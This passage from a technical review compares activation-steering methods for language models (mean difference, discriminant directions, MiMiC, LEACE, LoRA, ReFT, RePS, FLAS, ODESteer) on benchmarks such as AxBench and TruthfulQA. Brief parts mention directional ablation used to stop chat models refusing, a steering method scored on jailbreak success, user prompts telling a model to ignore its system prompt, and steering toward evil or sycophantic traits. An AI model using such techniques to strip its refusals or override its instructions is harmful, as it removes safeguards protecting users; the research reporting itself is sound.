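Sadeghi and Becker also transferred the directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral texts. A steering vector is a displacement, so the map $M_{A\to B}$ from model A to model B turns $v$ into $M_{A\to B}\,v$. Probe weights score activations, so they use the map from B to A and become $M_{B\to A}^\top w$. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 comparisons.

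But detection performance is close to its ceiling, which compresses the differences between probes. On a scale without that ceiling, probes were ahead in nine of 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

In another experiment, the researchers steered the models toward admitting ignorance on 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. They sorted the wrong answers by how often the model repeated them in five more attempts, leaving out questions where any attempt was correct. They called an error "uncertain" if it recurred at most twice and "confident" if it recurred at least four times. The entries below are increases in abstention, in percentage points, after steering along the mean difference.

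| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma | 18 | 2 | 1 |

A random direction with the same side effect raised abstention on uncertain errors by only 7, 9 and 1 points. Steering rarely produced a correct answer, even on questions the model sometimes got right. The detector's direction did worse than the mean difference in Llama (32 points versus 44) but about equally well in Qwen and Gemma. The gap between detecting and steering therefore depends on the concept. "Unknown" is also an unusual concept here, because the model already abstained on most of its example questions.

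The probe was also useful for choosing when to steer. Steering only on the questions it flagged increased abstentions on uncertain errors more than steering more weakly on every question, with the same loss of correct answers. The increases were 29 points versus 25 in Llama, 25 versus 12 in Qwen and 17 versus 15 in Gemma.

### How far the result reaches

The directions in this study all come from a formula, and trained probes can differ from them. When a flat boundary separates the two sets perfectly, logistic regression with a weak penalty approaches the boundary with the widest margin, whose direction may not match any that the formula gives. The smallest values of $\lambda$ don't give the true discriminant, because the estimated covariance has no inverse. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the direction approaches the part of the mean difference that lies outside the span of the variation within the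 sets.

The side effect was measured only on the next token of neutral sentences. Two directions that disturb Wikipedia text equally could differ in how much they disturb reasoning or a long reply to the steering prompt. When Sadeghi and Becker reread their results at side effects from a quarter to four times the chosen level, the best steering direction stayed at $3\tau$ or beyond in all six main combinations, but even four times the chosen level is mild. The study measured the probabilities of fixed answers and words, so the gains in margin may not change what the model writes.

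*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses generated text to study which instruction Llama 3.1 8B follows when two conflict, for instance when one asks for JSON and the other for plain text. A covariance-adjusted mean difference separated the cases best, but steering along it reached a compliance rate of only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering along the average of four logistic probes, one for each kind of conflict, reached 0.530. Probe weights can therefore steer well, and averaging may have helped by cancelling what was specific to each kind of conflict.

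A comparison needs a check on side effects. In the same experiments, another probe had an apparent compliance rate of 0.276 at one setting, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops.

### DynaSteer's gains with the discriminant

In *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the opposite ranking. Their method, DynaSteer, tries to keep a model reasoning correctly as it solves a mathematics problem. To collect examples, they stop the model at a sentence where it is uncertain and let it finish the solution several times. The activation at that sentence joins the desired set if every attempt gives the correct answer, or the undesired set if every attempt fails. They then select the attention heads with the most accurate probes, cluster the differences between desired and undesired activations, and compute a discriminant direction for each cluster and head.

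During generation, DynaSteer watches for early sentences with high average uncertainty. It discards such a sentence and has the model write it again under steering, with a strength of

$$\eta(h) = \alpha\tanh\left(\max\left\{0,\ \frac{m - w^\top h}{s}\right\}\right),$$

where $w$ is the discriminant direction and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the desired examples' scores. An activation that already scores at or above the desired mean receives no push.

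DynaSteer scored highest among the methods in its main comparison on all five tests and all three models. Wang and colleagues also replaced the discriminant with the mean difference on Qwen 3 1.7B, with these results in percent:

| Test | Unsteered | DynaSteer with mean difference | DynaSteer with discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.6 | 81.5 | 82.9 |
| MATH500 | 69.2 | 72.6 | 74.8 |
| AMC23 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 47.5 |
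| HumanEval+ (code) | 65.2 | 65.9 | 67.7 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 50.3 | 52.9 | 54.5 |

The discriminant did better on all five tests, though some of the differences are tiny. On AMC23, five percentage points correspond to two problems. The results are still some evidence for the discriminant, because they are consistent and because the tests scored finished solutions rather than the probabilities of prepared answers.

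But replacing the mean difference with the discriminant changed both the strength and the direction of steering, because DynaSteer uses the same vector to set both. With the mean difference, activations on correct paths received 39% as much steering as activations on wrong ones, and the discriminant reduced this unwanted steering. Better detection alone could therefore explain the improvement. A version that set the strength with the discriminant and moved the activation along the mean difference would separate the two effects. The comparison also did not hold side effects equal, and the formula doesn't scale the two vectors to the same length.

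DynaSteer's setting may also suit the discriminant better. One attention head's output usually has about a hundred coordinates, so its covariance is much easier to estimate than the whole residual stream's.

### When the two directions nearly coincide

The choice between the mean difference and the discriminant matters less when the angle between them is small. Pham and colleagues prove that this angle is small if the covariance, after adding $\gamma I$, has a small ratio between its largest and smallest variance. For example, if the variances range from 0.01 to 100, adding 100 to each reduces the largest possible angle from about 89 degrees to about 19. But the directions that detected best in Sadeghi and Becker's models used much less regularisation, and their cosines correspond to angles of roughly 63 to 76 degrees.

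In the steering results, the most discriminating directions were usually not the most effective for steering. This also weakens the case for judging steering vectors by a discriminant criterion, as Pham and colleagues do.

Their own method, which adds a mean difference after a random nonlinear map, doesn't require the two directions to be the same. When steering covered all tokens, it had a higher success rate for jailbreaks (getting a model to comply with harmful requests) than an existing mean-based method in every model. The largest gain was about 6 percentage points on a test of 100 requests. This comparison supports using information beyond the ordinary mean difference, but it doesn't test the discriminant direction.

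### Steering vectors and sparse-autoencoder features

Another way to check a steering vector is to look for the concept inside it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and many of these features seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (ICML 2026), Shukla reasons that a vector that steers toward a concept should contain that concept's feature.

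The test covered 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The matching feature was among a steering vector's 20 strongest features in at most 0.4% of cases, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors computed directly from activations contained mostly features for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's behaviour most but were nearly orthogonal to the matching features.

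One explanation is that steering often works through something other than the concept's own representation. The autoencoder could also be the problem, because it learns to reconstruct whole activations and may decompose a difference between them poorly. People also usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, so the name describes what the feature detects, which may differ from what steering with it produces.

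### The ratio needs a different measure of distance

These findings count mainly against measuring steps by their ordinary length. Suppose $\Sigma$ has an inverse and a step $v$ has the cost

$$\lVert v\rVert^2 + \lambda\,v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v.$$

The first term is the squared ordinary length, and the second is $\lambda$ times the squared standardised length, which is large for unusual movements. The step that raises the log-likelihood ratio most for a given cost points along

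$$(I+\lambda\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\,\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

which is exactly the family that Sadeghi and Becker tested. All its members thus pursue the same log-likelihood ratio and differ only in how heavily they penalise unusual movements. The discriminant has no penalty, and the mean difference is the limit of a very heavy one. The best steering results came with a heavier penalty than the best detection results did.

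For probe-based steering, this suggests choosing the penalty on the probe's weights by how well the vector steers rather than how well the probe classifies. The penalty has a similar effect to $\lambda$, since a very strong penalty makes logistic regression weights nearly proportional to the mean difference. Methods that follow a nonlinear ratio may have the same problem as the discriminant, because ODESteer also measures its steps by ordinary length, but the study did not include these methods.

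The penalty still doesn't account for the later layers. The ideal direction for steering with a small side effect would depend on how those layers turn a movement in the activations into the desired text and how much the same movement changes unrelated text. A likelihood ratio over activations contains neither piece of information, but training a vector on the ratio over texts can capture the first. The ratio over activations is better supported as a way to decide when to steer, because that is a detection problem.

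## How does this compare with other edits, prompting and fine-tuning?

In most of the steering comparisons, the mean difference worked better than the direction along which the likelihood ratio rises fastest. The mean difference also follows from a different goal, moving the undesired activations so that they resemble the desired ones as a population. Several other edits start from similar goals, while prompting and fine-tuning don't need a direction.

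### Matching means and covariances

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) derives the affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) that gives undesired activations the same mean as desired ones while moving them the smallest average squared distance. The map adds $\mu_+-\mu_-$ once, whatever the covariances are. This argument for the mean difference is more general than the one from the likelihood ratio, and it also determines the length of the step.

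They then required the covariances to match as well. The result is MiMiC, short for minimally modified counterfactuals:

$$h' = \mu_+ + W(h-\mu_-), \qquad W = \Sigma_-^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_-^{1/2}\,\Sigma_+\,\Sigma_-^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_-^{-1/2}.$$

The matrix $W$ transforms the undesired activations so that their covariance matches that of the desired ones, $W\Sigma_-W = \Sigma_+$. Other matrices would also match the covariances, because rotating a round distribution doesn't change its shape, but $W$ moves the activations least. For Gaussian activations, $W$ is also the optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into the other with the smallest average squared distance moved. If the covariances are equal, $W$ is the identity and MiMiC just adds the mean difference. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) concludes that mean-difference steering implicitly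 assumes equal covariances.

With a single coordinate, the formula is

$$h' = \mu_+ + \frac{\sigma_+}{\sigma_-}(h-\mu_-).$$

Suppose the undesired activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the desired ones have mean 3. For activations starting at −2, 0 and 2, the table compares matching the distribution with following the gradient of the log-likelihood ratio until the ratio stops rising.

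| Standard deviation of desired activations | Matching sends −2, 0, 2 to | Climbing the ratio sends them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5 | Upward without end |
| 0.5 | 2, 3, 4 | All to 4 |
| 2 | −1, 3, 7 | −2 downward without end, 0 and 2 upward without end |

With equal spreads, both methods move activations in the same direction, but only matching stops. When the desired activations are more tightly packed, the ratio peaks two standard deviations above their mean, and climbing it brings every activation to that point. This erases differences between activations that may carry other information about the text. When the desired activations are more spread out, climbing moves the activation at −2 away from the desired mean, because values far below zero are more probable under the wider distribution.

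Matching moves the population of activations to a fixed target, and the map is meant to be applied only once. In the equal-spread case, applying it twice would overshoot the target and move the average activation to 6. MiMiC is also defined to leave desired activations unchanged, so using it during generation requires a way to identify the undesired ones.

### Transporting each coordinate separately

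For 4,096 coordinates, $W$ has 16.8 million entries. Linear-AcT (linear activation transport), which researchers at Apple published in 2024, avoids estimating such a matrix by treating every coordinate separately. It sorts the undesired values $a_i$ and the desired values $b_i$ of a coordinate, pairs them by rank and fits a line:

$$h' = \omega h + \beta, \qquad \omega = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}, \qquad \beta = \bar b - \omega\,\bar a.$$

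If the undesired values are 1, 2 and 3 and the desired ones are 4, 6 and 8, then $\omega = 2$ and $\beta = 2$, and the line maps 1 to 4, 2 to 6 and 3 to 8. A strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 moves the activation part of the way, to $(1-\lambda)h + \lambda(\omega h+\beta)$.

Linear-AcT is simple, but it ignores correlations between coordinates. If two coordinates rise together in the undesired set and move in opposite directions in the desired set, but each on its own has the same distribution in both sets, Linear-AcT leaves them unchanged, while MiMiC would change their correlation.

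### Removing a direction

Directional ablation deletes whatever an activation contains along a unit vector $d$:

$$h' = h - (d^\top h)\,d.$$

Directional ablation sets the activation's component along $d$ to zero, however large it was before. Researchers have used it to stop chat models from refusing requests. Because ablation is linear, one can also build it into the weights by applying it to every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

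Concept erasure has the stricter goal of preventing any linear classifier from recovering the concept better than chance. As Singh and colleagues explain, this holds exactly when the desired and undesired sets have the same mean. Projecting out the mean difference achieves this, but projecting out a detector's weights generally doesn't. In the earlier example, the means are $(1.5,0)$ and $(-1.5,0)$, and the discriminant direction is $(1,2)$. Removing that direction leaves the means differing by $(2.4,-1.2)$, so another linear classifier can still find the concept.

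LEACE, an erasure method from 2023, makes the smallest change that equalises the means. For two sets, writing $\Delta\mu$ for the mean difference and $\mu$ and $\Sigma_h$ for the mean and covariance of all activations together, its formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_h^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_h^{-1}\Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu.$$

The fraction measures the concept along the discriminant direction, which suits detection, and the edit then moves the activation along the mean difference, which suits intervention.

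But erasure is often the wrong goal for steering. Singh and colleagues warn that a model with no representation of toxicity may no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text, and could even write toxic text more often.

### Controllers, conceptors and recursive feature machines

Feedback-controlled steering corrects the activations at several layers in turn. At layer $k$, the error $e_k$ is the distance still left between the steered activations' mean and the desired mean, as a vector. A standard engineering controller then adds

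$$u_k = K_P\,e_k + K_I\sum_{j<k} e_j + K_D\,(e_k-e_{k-1}).$$

The $K_P$ term alone is ordinary mean-difference steering. The $K_I$ term strengthens the correction when an error persists, and the $K_D$ term limits overshooting. The method minimises a distance to a target. ODESteer also recomputes its step after each move, but in this method the model's layers run between corrections, so the controller can respond to their effects.

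A conceptor is a matrix $C$ that reproduces the desired activations as well as possible under a penalty on its size. It minimises $\mathbb{E}\lVert h-Ch\rVert^2 + a^{-2}\lVert C\rVert_F^2$, where the last norm is the sum of squared entries, and the solution is

$$C = R\,(R+a^{-2}I)^{-1}, \qquad R=\mathbb{E}[hh^\top].$$

Conceptor steering replaces $h$ by a multiple of $Ch$. With $a=1$, $C$ keeps 90% of the component of $h$ along a principal direction of $R$ where the mean square is 9, but only 9% where the mean square is 0.1. A conceptor therefore suppresses the directions with a small mean square, which a discriminant tends to emphasise. It doesn't compare desired with undesired activations unless it is combined with a second conceptor, for example by using $I-C$ to represent what lies outside the undesired set.

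Recursive feature machines learn a direction by predicting labels. They fit a nonlinear predictor $f$ based on similarities between activations, average the matrix $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$ over the examples, and use this average to redefine similarity before fitting again. After a few rounds, the steering direction is the average matrix's leading eigenvector, along which the prediction is most sensitive. One then has to set its sign from the labels. For a linear probe, this method returns the probe weights. If $f$ estimated the log-odds, it would compress the gradients of a nonlinear likelihood ratio into one direction.

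### Low-rank trained edits

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and representation fine-tuning (ReFT) usually train on the likelihood of desired texts alone. LoRA changes a weight matrix $M$ of the model to

$$M' = M + \alpha BA,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices that share a small inner dimension $r$, the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 4, training adjusts about 33,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

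The best-known form of ReFT, LoReFT, edits activations and leaves the weights as they are:

$$h' = h + \alpha R^\top(Ah+b-Rh).$$

The $r$ rows of $R$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so $Rh$ gives the activation's coordinates in a small subspace. At $\alpha=1$, the edit replaces these coordinates with $Ah+b$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. LoReFT therefore learns new values for the coordinates, whereas an added steering vector only shifts the existing values by a learned amount. Either edit can also be trained with a preference objective such as RePS.

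### How AxBench works

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares many of these methods under the same conditions. It tests them at layers 10 and 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each of these four layers, it uses 500 concepts sampled from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. Each concept comes with 72 texts that contain it and 72 that do not.

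In the detection task, a method scores unseen texts for the presence of the concept. Some of the negative examples use a related word in another sense, so simple word matching should fail. In the steering task, the model answers ten ordinary instructions while the method is used to add the concept to its answers. For methods with an adjustable strength, five of the instructions are used to choose among 14 strengths and the other five to calculate the score.

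GPT-4o mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which also runs from 0 to 2. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a fluent answer without the concept scores 0.

### The 2025 rankings

These are averages over the four sites. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it.

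| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (Gemma 2 2B only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained on desired texts | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Prompting steered best, followed by the fine-tuning methods. ReFT-r1, introduced with the benchmark, was the only activation method that came close to them. It learns a single vector for both detecting a concept and steering toward it. The vector is trained to make the desired texts more likely, with a steering strength that depends on how strongly it detects the concept.

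The linear probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did but steered less than half as well, which agrees with the results on detecting and steering directions. Prompting steered much better than either. On Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, prompting scored 1.075 and the mean difference scored 0.322.

The data may have disadvantaged methods that contrast activations. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contain the concepts, while Gemma wrote the training texts without them. The mean difference in activations between the two sets therefore also includes the difference between the two models' writing styles. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914 on detection, and Wu and colleagues say it exploits statistical biases in machine-written text.

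The lowest score in the table, an average of 0.026 for the vector trained on desired texts, also reflects the training setup more than the method. When many of the same researchers later trained such vectors with randomly varied strengths and searched a wider range of settings, the average rose to 0.65.

### How far RePS closed the gap

That later result comes from the RePS paper, in which Wu and colleagues compared RePS with BiPO and with plain training on the desired texts.

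| Model and layer | Prompting | RePS | Desired texts only | BiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.663 | 0.199 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.568 | 0.173 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.788 | 0.217 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 | 0.580 | 0.179 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | 1.230 | 1.219 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | 1.269 | 1.228 | – |

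On Gemma 2, RePS averaged 0.72, which closed about half of the gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting. Most of that improvement came with the better-trained vector, which scored 0.65, and the contrast with undesired texts added only 0.07. On Gemma 3, the contrast added 0.01 and 0.04. The Gemma 3 tests used 100 concepts and allowed longer answers, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others.

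More flexible edits did not consistently improve steering. When trained with RePS, both LoRA and LoReFT beat prompting at both layers tested in Gemma 2 2B, with scores from 0.758 to 0.805. But on Gemma 3 27B, LoRA scored 0.982 and LoReFT scored 0.436, both below the steering vector. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) also found that a trained shift steered almost as well as a rank-8 LoRA on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B.

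### HyperSteer and the 2026 results

All these methods need training examples for every concept. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept and the steered model's activations on the user's prompt, so the vector can differ from prompt to prompt. After training on about 16,000 concepts, HyperSteer scored slightly higher than prompting on concepts it had seen. On new concepts it scored lower than prompting but higher than ReFT-r1 vectors trained specifically for their concepts.

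Two papers from May 2026 report higher scores than prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started by measuring what a steering prompt does to the activations of the reply. It changed some tokens strongly and hardly affected others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), therefore computes a strength for each token from its activation, as CLAS does, but the strength can't change sign within a reply:

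$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\ w^\top h+b)\,z.$$

The direction $z$ is learned along with $w$ and $b$. The best version acts at every layer and is trained to minimize the squared difference between its activations and the prompted model's on the same reply. This makes it another matching method, with a separate target for each token.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced FLAS, which moves the activation in several steps, as ODESteer does. A small transformer computes the velocity from the activations and a description of the concept. Training maximises the likelihood of desired texts and penalises similar velocities for different concepts. It uses no undesired texts.

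The table gives scores for steering at layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models, except for PSR, which acts at all layers. "Seen" concepts are those a method was trained on. Prompting needs no training, so its two columns differ only in which concepts they cover.

| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, new | 9B, seen | 9B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| RePS vector | 0.606 | – | 0.892 | – |
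| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | – | 1.120 | – |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

FLAS has the highest scores of these methods, but its lead over prompting on new concepts falls from 0.253 on the smaller model to 0.022 on the larger one. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller model was about ±0.05, so 0.022 could easily be noise. PSR's lead also shrinks, from 0.140 to 0.045. On the smaller model, PSR gained by expressing the concept more strongly, but its answers were noticeably less relevant. Since prompting improves with model size, these results don't show that either method would beat it on a larger model.

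Taking several steps did help FLAS. On new concepts in Gemma 2 2B, it scored 0.837 with one step and 1.015 with three, and ten steps brought no clear further gain. But neither FLAS nor PSR raises a likelihood ratio. Jin and colleagues discuss ODESteer but don't test it, so the AxBench results don't show how well following a nonlinear likelihood ratio would work on that benchmark.

Activation transport (Linear-AcT) scored 0.144 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.270 on Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, a little below the mean difference on both. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports more favourable results for Linear-AcT. On 50 concepts in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, Linear-AcT raised the score by 128% over no steering, counting only concepts where the answers stayed reasonably fluent and relevant. A stricter quality threshold raised the figure to 138%, but only because it excluded concepts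 that Linear-AcT had handled badly.

The unsteered models in that study scored about 0.16, presumably because some concepts appear in answers even without steering. The original benchmark used different models and concepts, but this suggests that its scores of 0.1 to 0.2 may reflect little or no successful steering.

### Problems with the concepts and the judge

Some of the low scores may reflect poor concept labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B by comparing when they were active with the tags users gave Stack Exchange posts. With the new labels, the features steered about as well as the LoRA baseline on several topics, though prompting also improved and stayed ahead. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature and used different concepts, so better labels explain only part of the change.

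Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge, GPT-4o mini, gave a concept score of zero to some answers that clearly matched the concept. In a small trial, students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that it favoured one kind of method. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the concepts as too fine-grained and the instructions as not written to test them. A model that can work an obscure feature into an unrelated answer may not be as good at becoming more truthful.

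### What the methods cost

| Method | Data for a new concept | Training | Extra work per generated token | Adjusting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A description | None | Attention to the extra prompt tokens | By rewording |
| Mean difference | 144 labelled texts in AxBench | One forward pass per text | One vector addition | Any strength, either sign |
| MiMiC | Enough texts to estimate two covariances | One forward pass per text, then matrix calculations | 16.8 million multiplications for 4,096 coordinates | Partial moves; an inverse exists |
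| RePS vector | 72 text pairs | 5 to 8 minutes | One vector addition | Any strength, either sign |
| LoRA or LoReFT | 72 desired texts in AxBench | Gradient training | None for merged LoRA; small for LoReFT | By a scale factor |
| HyperSteer | A description | One run on about 16,000 concepts | One vector addition, after a second network has read the prompt | By scaling the vector |
| FLAS | A description | One run on about 16,000 concepts | Three passes through a small network | By the length of the flow |

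Most of this overhead is small. At one layer, MiMiC adds about 0.2% to the multiplications that a model with eight billion weights already does for each token. For FLAS on Gemma 2 9B, three passes through a network with 255 million weights add at most about 8%. Merging LoRA into the weights removes its overhead, but a server that handles many concepts at once then can't use one copy of the model for all of them.

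The larger practical difference is that, as Sun and colleagues note, steering requires access to the model's internals, while prompting also works through a company's interface. Linear-AcT needs about the same data as a mean difference and uses one multiplication and one addition per coordinate at each layer where it is applied.

An edit that leaves the weights unchanged is easy to switch off. Giving it a negative strength doesn't necessarily produce the opposite behaviour, although RePS vectors did suppress concepts this way. On Gemma 3 12B, they scored 1.035 out of 2 for leaving the concept out of an otherwise good answer, compared with 1.297 for a prompt that told the model to avoid it.

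### When is prompting enough?

If a few words can describe the behaviour and the model follows instructions well, prompting is hard to beat. On AxBench, prompting scored 1.547 with Gemma 3 27B, compared with 1.269 for the best steering vector. Prompting also did better on IFEval, a test of formatting instructions in which a script instead of a judge checks the answers. Heyman and Vandeputte found that Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of these instructions with prompting and 71.9% with the best steering method. Some of the instructions specify details, such as the number of sections, that a single direction can't convey. When those instructions were excluded, one version of PSR beat prompting on three of four models.

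Steering can still help when the instruction is already in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of formatting instructions that each model followed. The steering method is single-layer PSR, trained on the likelihood of desired texts.

| Model | Prompting | PSR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5 | 62.8 | 89.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 54.9 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 62.7 | 85.5 |
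| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 66.1 | 93.1 |

The combination lowered coherence by up to 6 points out of 100, with the largest loss in Mistral and almost none in Gemma 2 9B.

Steering is also harder for a user to override than a system prompt. In the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues had users tell the model to ignore a system prompt that prohibited certain behaviours. On Gemma 3 12B, the steering vector scored 0.870 for suppressing the behaviour, compared with 0.427 for a system prompt before the user's message and 0.171 for one after it. On the 27B model, the scores were 0.734, 0.275 and 0.135. But when the attack consisted of many examples of the prohibited behaviour, a system prompt after the message worked about as well as the vector. Vectors that act on only a few prompt tokens, like those of Bao and colleagues, are easier to override.

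The strength of a steering vector can also be varied continuously, which is useful when someone wants a particular amount of a behaviour, such as the relationship-seeking that Kirk and colleagues studied. AxBench and IFEval don't test whether prompts carefully worded to ask for different degrees of a behaviour could give the same control.

On personality traits, trained steering slightly outperformed prompting at the same level of coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte steered models toward evil, sycophantic and hallucinating replies, with these average trait scores out of 100:

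| Model | Prompting | PSR, all layers | Mean difference, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 92.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 96.4 | 30.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.6 | 83.9 | 34.8 |

Only the difference between prompting and PSR in Qwen is large. PSR had an advantage because it trained on prompted replies that had shown the trait and stayed coherent. Mean-difference steering did far worse than prompting at equal coherence, so the steering method that needs the least compute isn't a substitute for a prompt here.

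## How well do the methods do on the same tests, and outside them?

The published tests of ODESteer and COBRAS use three tasks other than AxBench: truthfulness, helpfulness and toxicity. Zhao and colleagues set up the tests for ODESteer, and Dalili and colleagues extended that code to test COBRAS. Both groups steered one layer of the same four models (Falcon-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and averaged results over three runs. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the versions tested were not instruction-tuned.

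### The three tests

For truthfulness, both groups fitted each method on about half of the 817 TruthfulQA questions, tested it on the other half and then swapped the halves. They used two fine-tuned Llama 2 models to judge the answers, one for truth and the other for informativeness. The scores in Zhao and colleagues' paper equal the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative answers, whereas Dalili and colleagues count the answers that are both. If half the answers are true and only the other half are informative, the product is 25% but the count is zero.

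The way truthfulness and informativeness are combined into one score can change a ranking. On Falcon-7B, 62.9% of Spherical Steering's answers were true and 71.6% were informative, compared with 45.5% and 93.4% for COBRAS. Spherical Steering leads by 45.0 to 42.5 when the score is found by multiplying the two rates, but COBRAS leads by 40.3 to 37.7 when the score counts only answers that are both true and informative.

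The helpfulness test uses UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with an accepted and a rejected reply to each. The methods learn from 10,000 such pairs and then steer replies to 500 new prompts. A reward model, which is a network trained to predict human preferences between replies, gives each steered reply a score $s_i$ and each unsteered reply a score $s_i^0$. The main measure is the win rate,

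$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbb{1}(s_i>s_i^0)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}(s_i=s_i^0)\right],$$

in which $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A method with no effect on quality scores about 50%. The win rate ignores the size of each difference, so slightly better replies to 300 prompts and much worse ones to 200 still give 60%. With 500 prompts, chance alone typically moves a rate near 50% by about two points.

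For toxicity, the models continue 500 toxic sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text. The Perspective API, an online classifier, estimates how likely a reader is to find each continuation toxic. Perplexity is computed with GPT-2 XL, and the diversity score is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, which is two thirds for "very very very good". The methods are trained on labelled comments from a different dataset, so this test already requires some transfer.

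### ODESteer's lead over its baselines

Zhao and colleagues report that ODESteer improves results by 5.7% on TruthfulQA, 2.5% on UltraFeedback and 2.4% on RealToxicityPrompts. These figures match its average lead, in percentage points, over the best baseline for each of the four models.

| Model | True × informative, ODESteer and best baseline | Win rate, ODESteer and best baseline | Toxicity, ODESteer and best baseline |
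|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 42.2, 37.2 (MiMiC) | 56.3, 52.8 (contrastive activation addition) | 0.188, 0.193 (Householder pseudo-rotation) |
| Mistral-7B | 59.9, 50.4 (Householder pseudo-rotation) | 56.1, 54.6 (Linear-AcT) | 0.109, 0.127 (Householder pseudo-rotation) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2, 57.0 (Householder pseudo-rotation) | 58.2, 56.3 (Linear-AcT) | 0.116, 0.155 (Householder pseudo-rotation) |
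| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7, 68.6 (TruthFlow) | 54.5, 51.5 (RE-Control) | 0.121, 0.156 (RE-Control) |

TruthFlow trains a network to produce a steering vector for each activation, and RE-Control follows the gradient of a trained value network. The other two baselines are inference-time intervention and representation engineering, which steers along the direction in which the activation differences vary most.

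ODESteer came first in all twelve comparisons, but its competitors had unequal chances. Zhao and colleagues mention a search over steering strengths only for inference-time intervention and representation engineering, and say that they generally followed the original papers' settings for the baselines. Dalili and colleagues later tried several strengths for contrastive activation addition too, which makes a large difference to the truthfulness scores:

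| Model | Contrastive activation addition, Zhao | ODESteer, Zhao | Contrastive activation addition, Dalili | ODESteer, Dalili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 35.0 | 42.2 | 37.9 | 32.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.9 | 59.9 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9 | 70.7 | 67.7 | 69.2 |

ODESteer's lead over the fixed mean difference shrank from 14.0 points to 2.0 on Mistral and from 11.5 to 1.5 on Llama. Differences in how truth and informativeness were combined have too small an effect to explain this, so much of the original lead probably came from steering too weakly with the mean difference.

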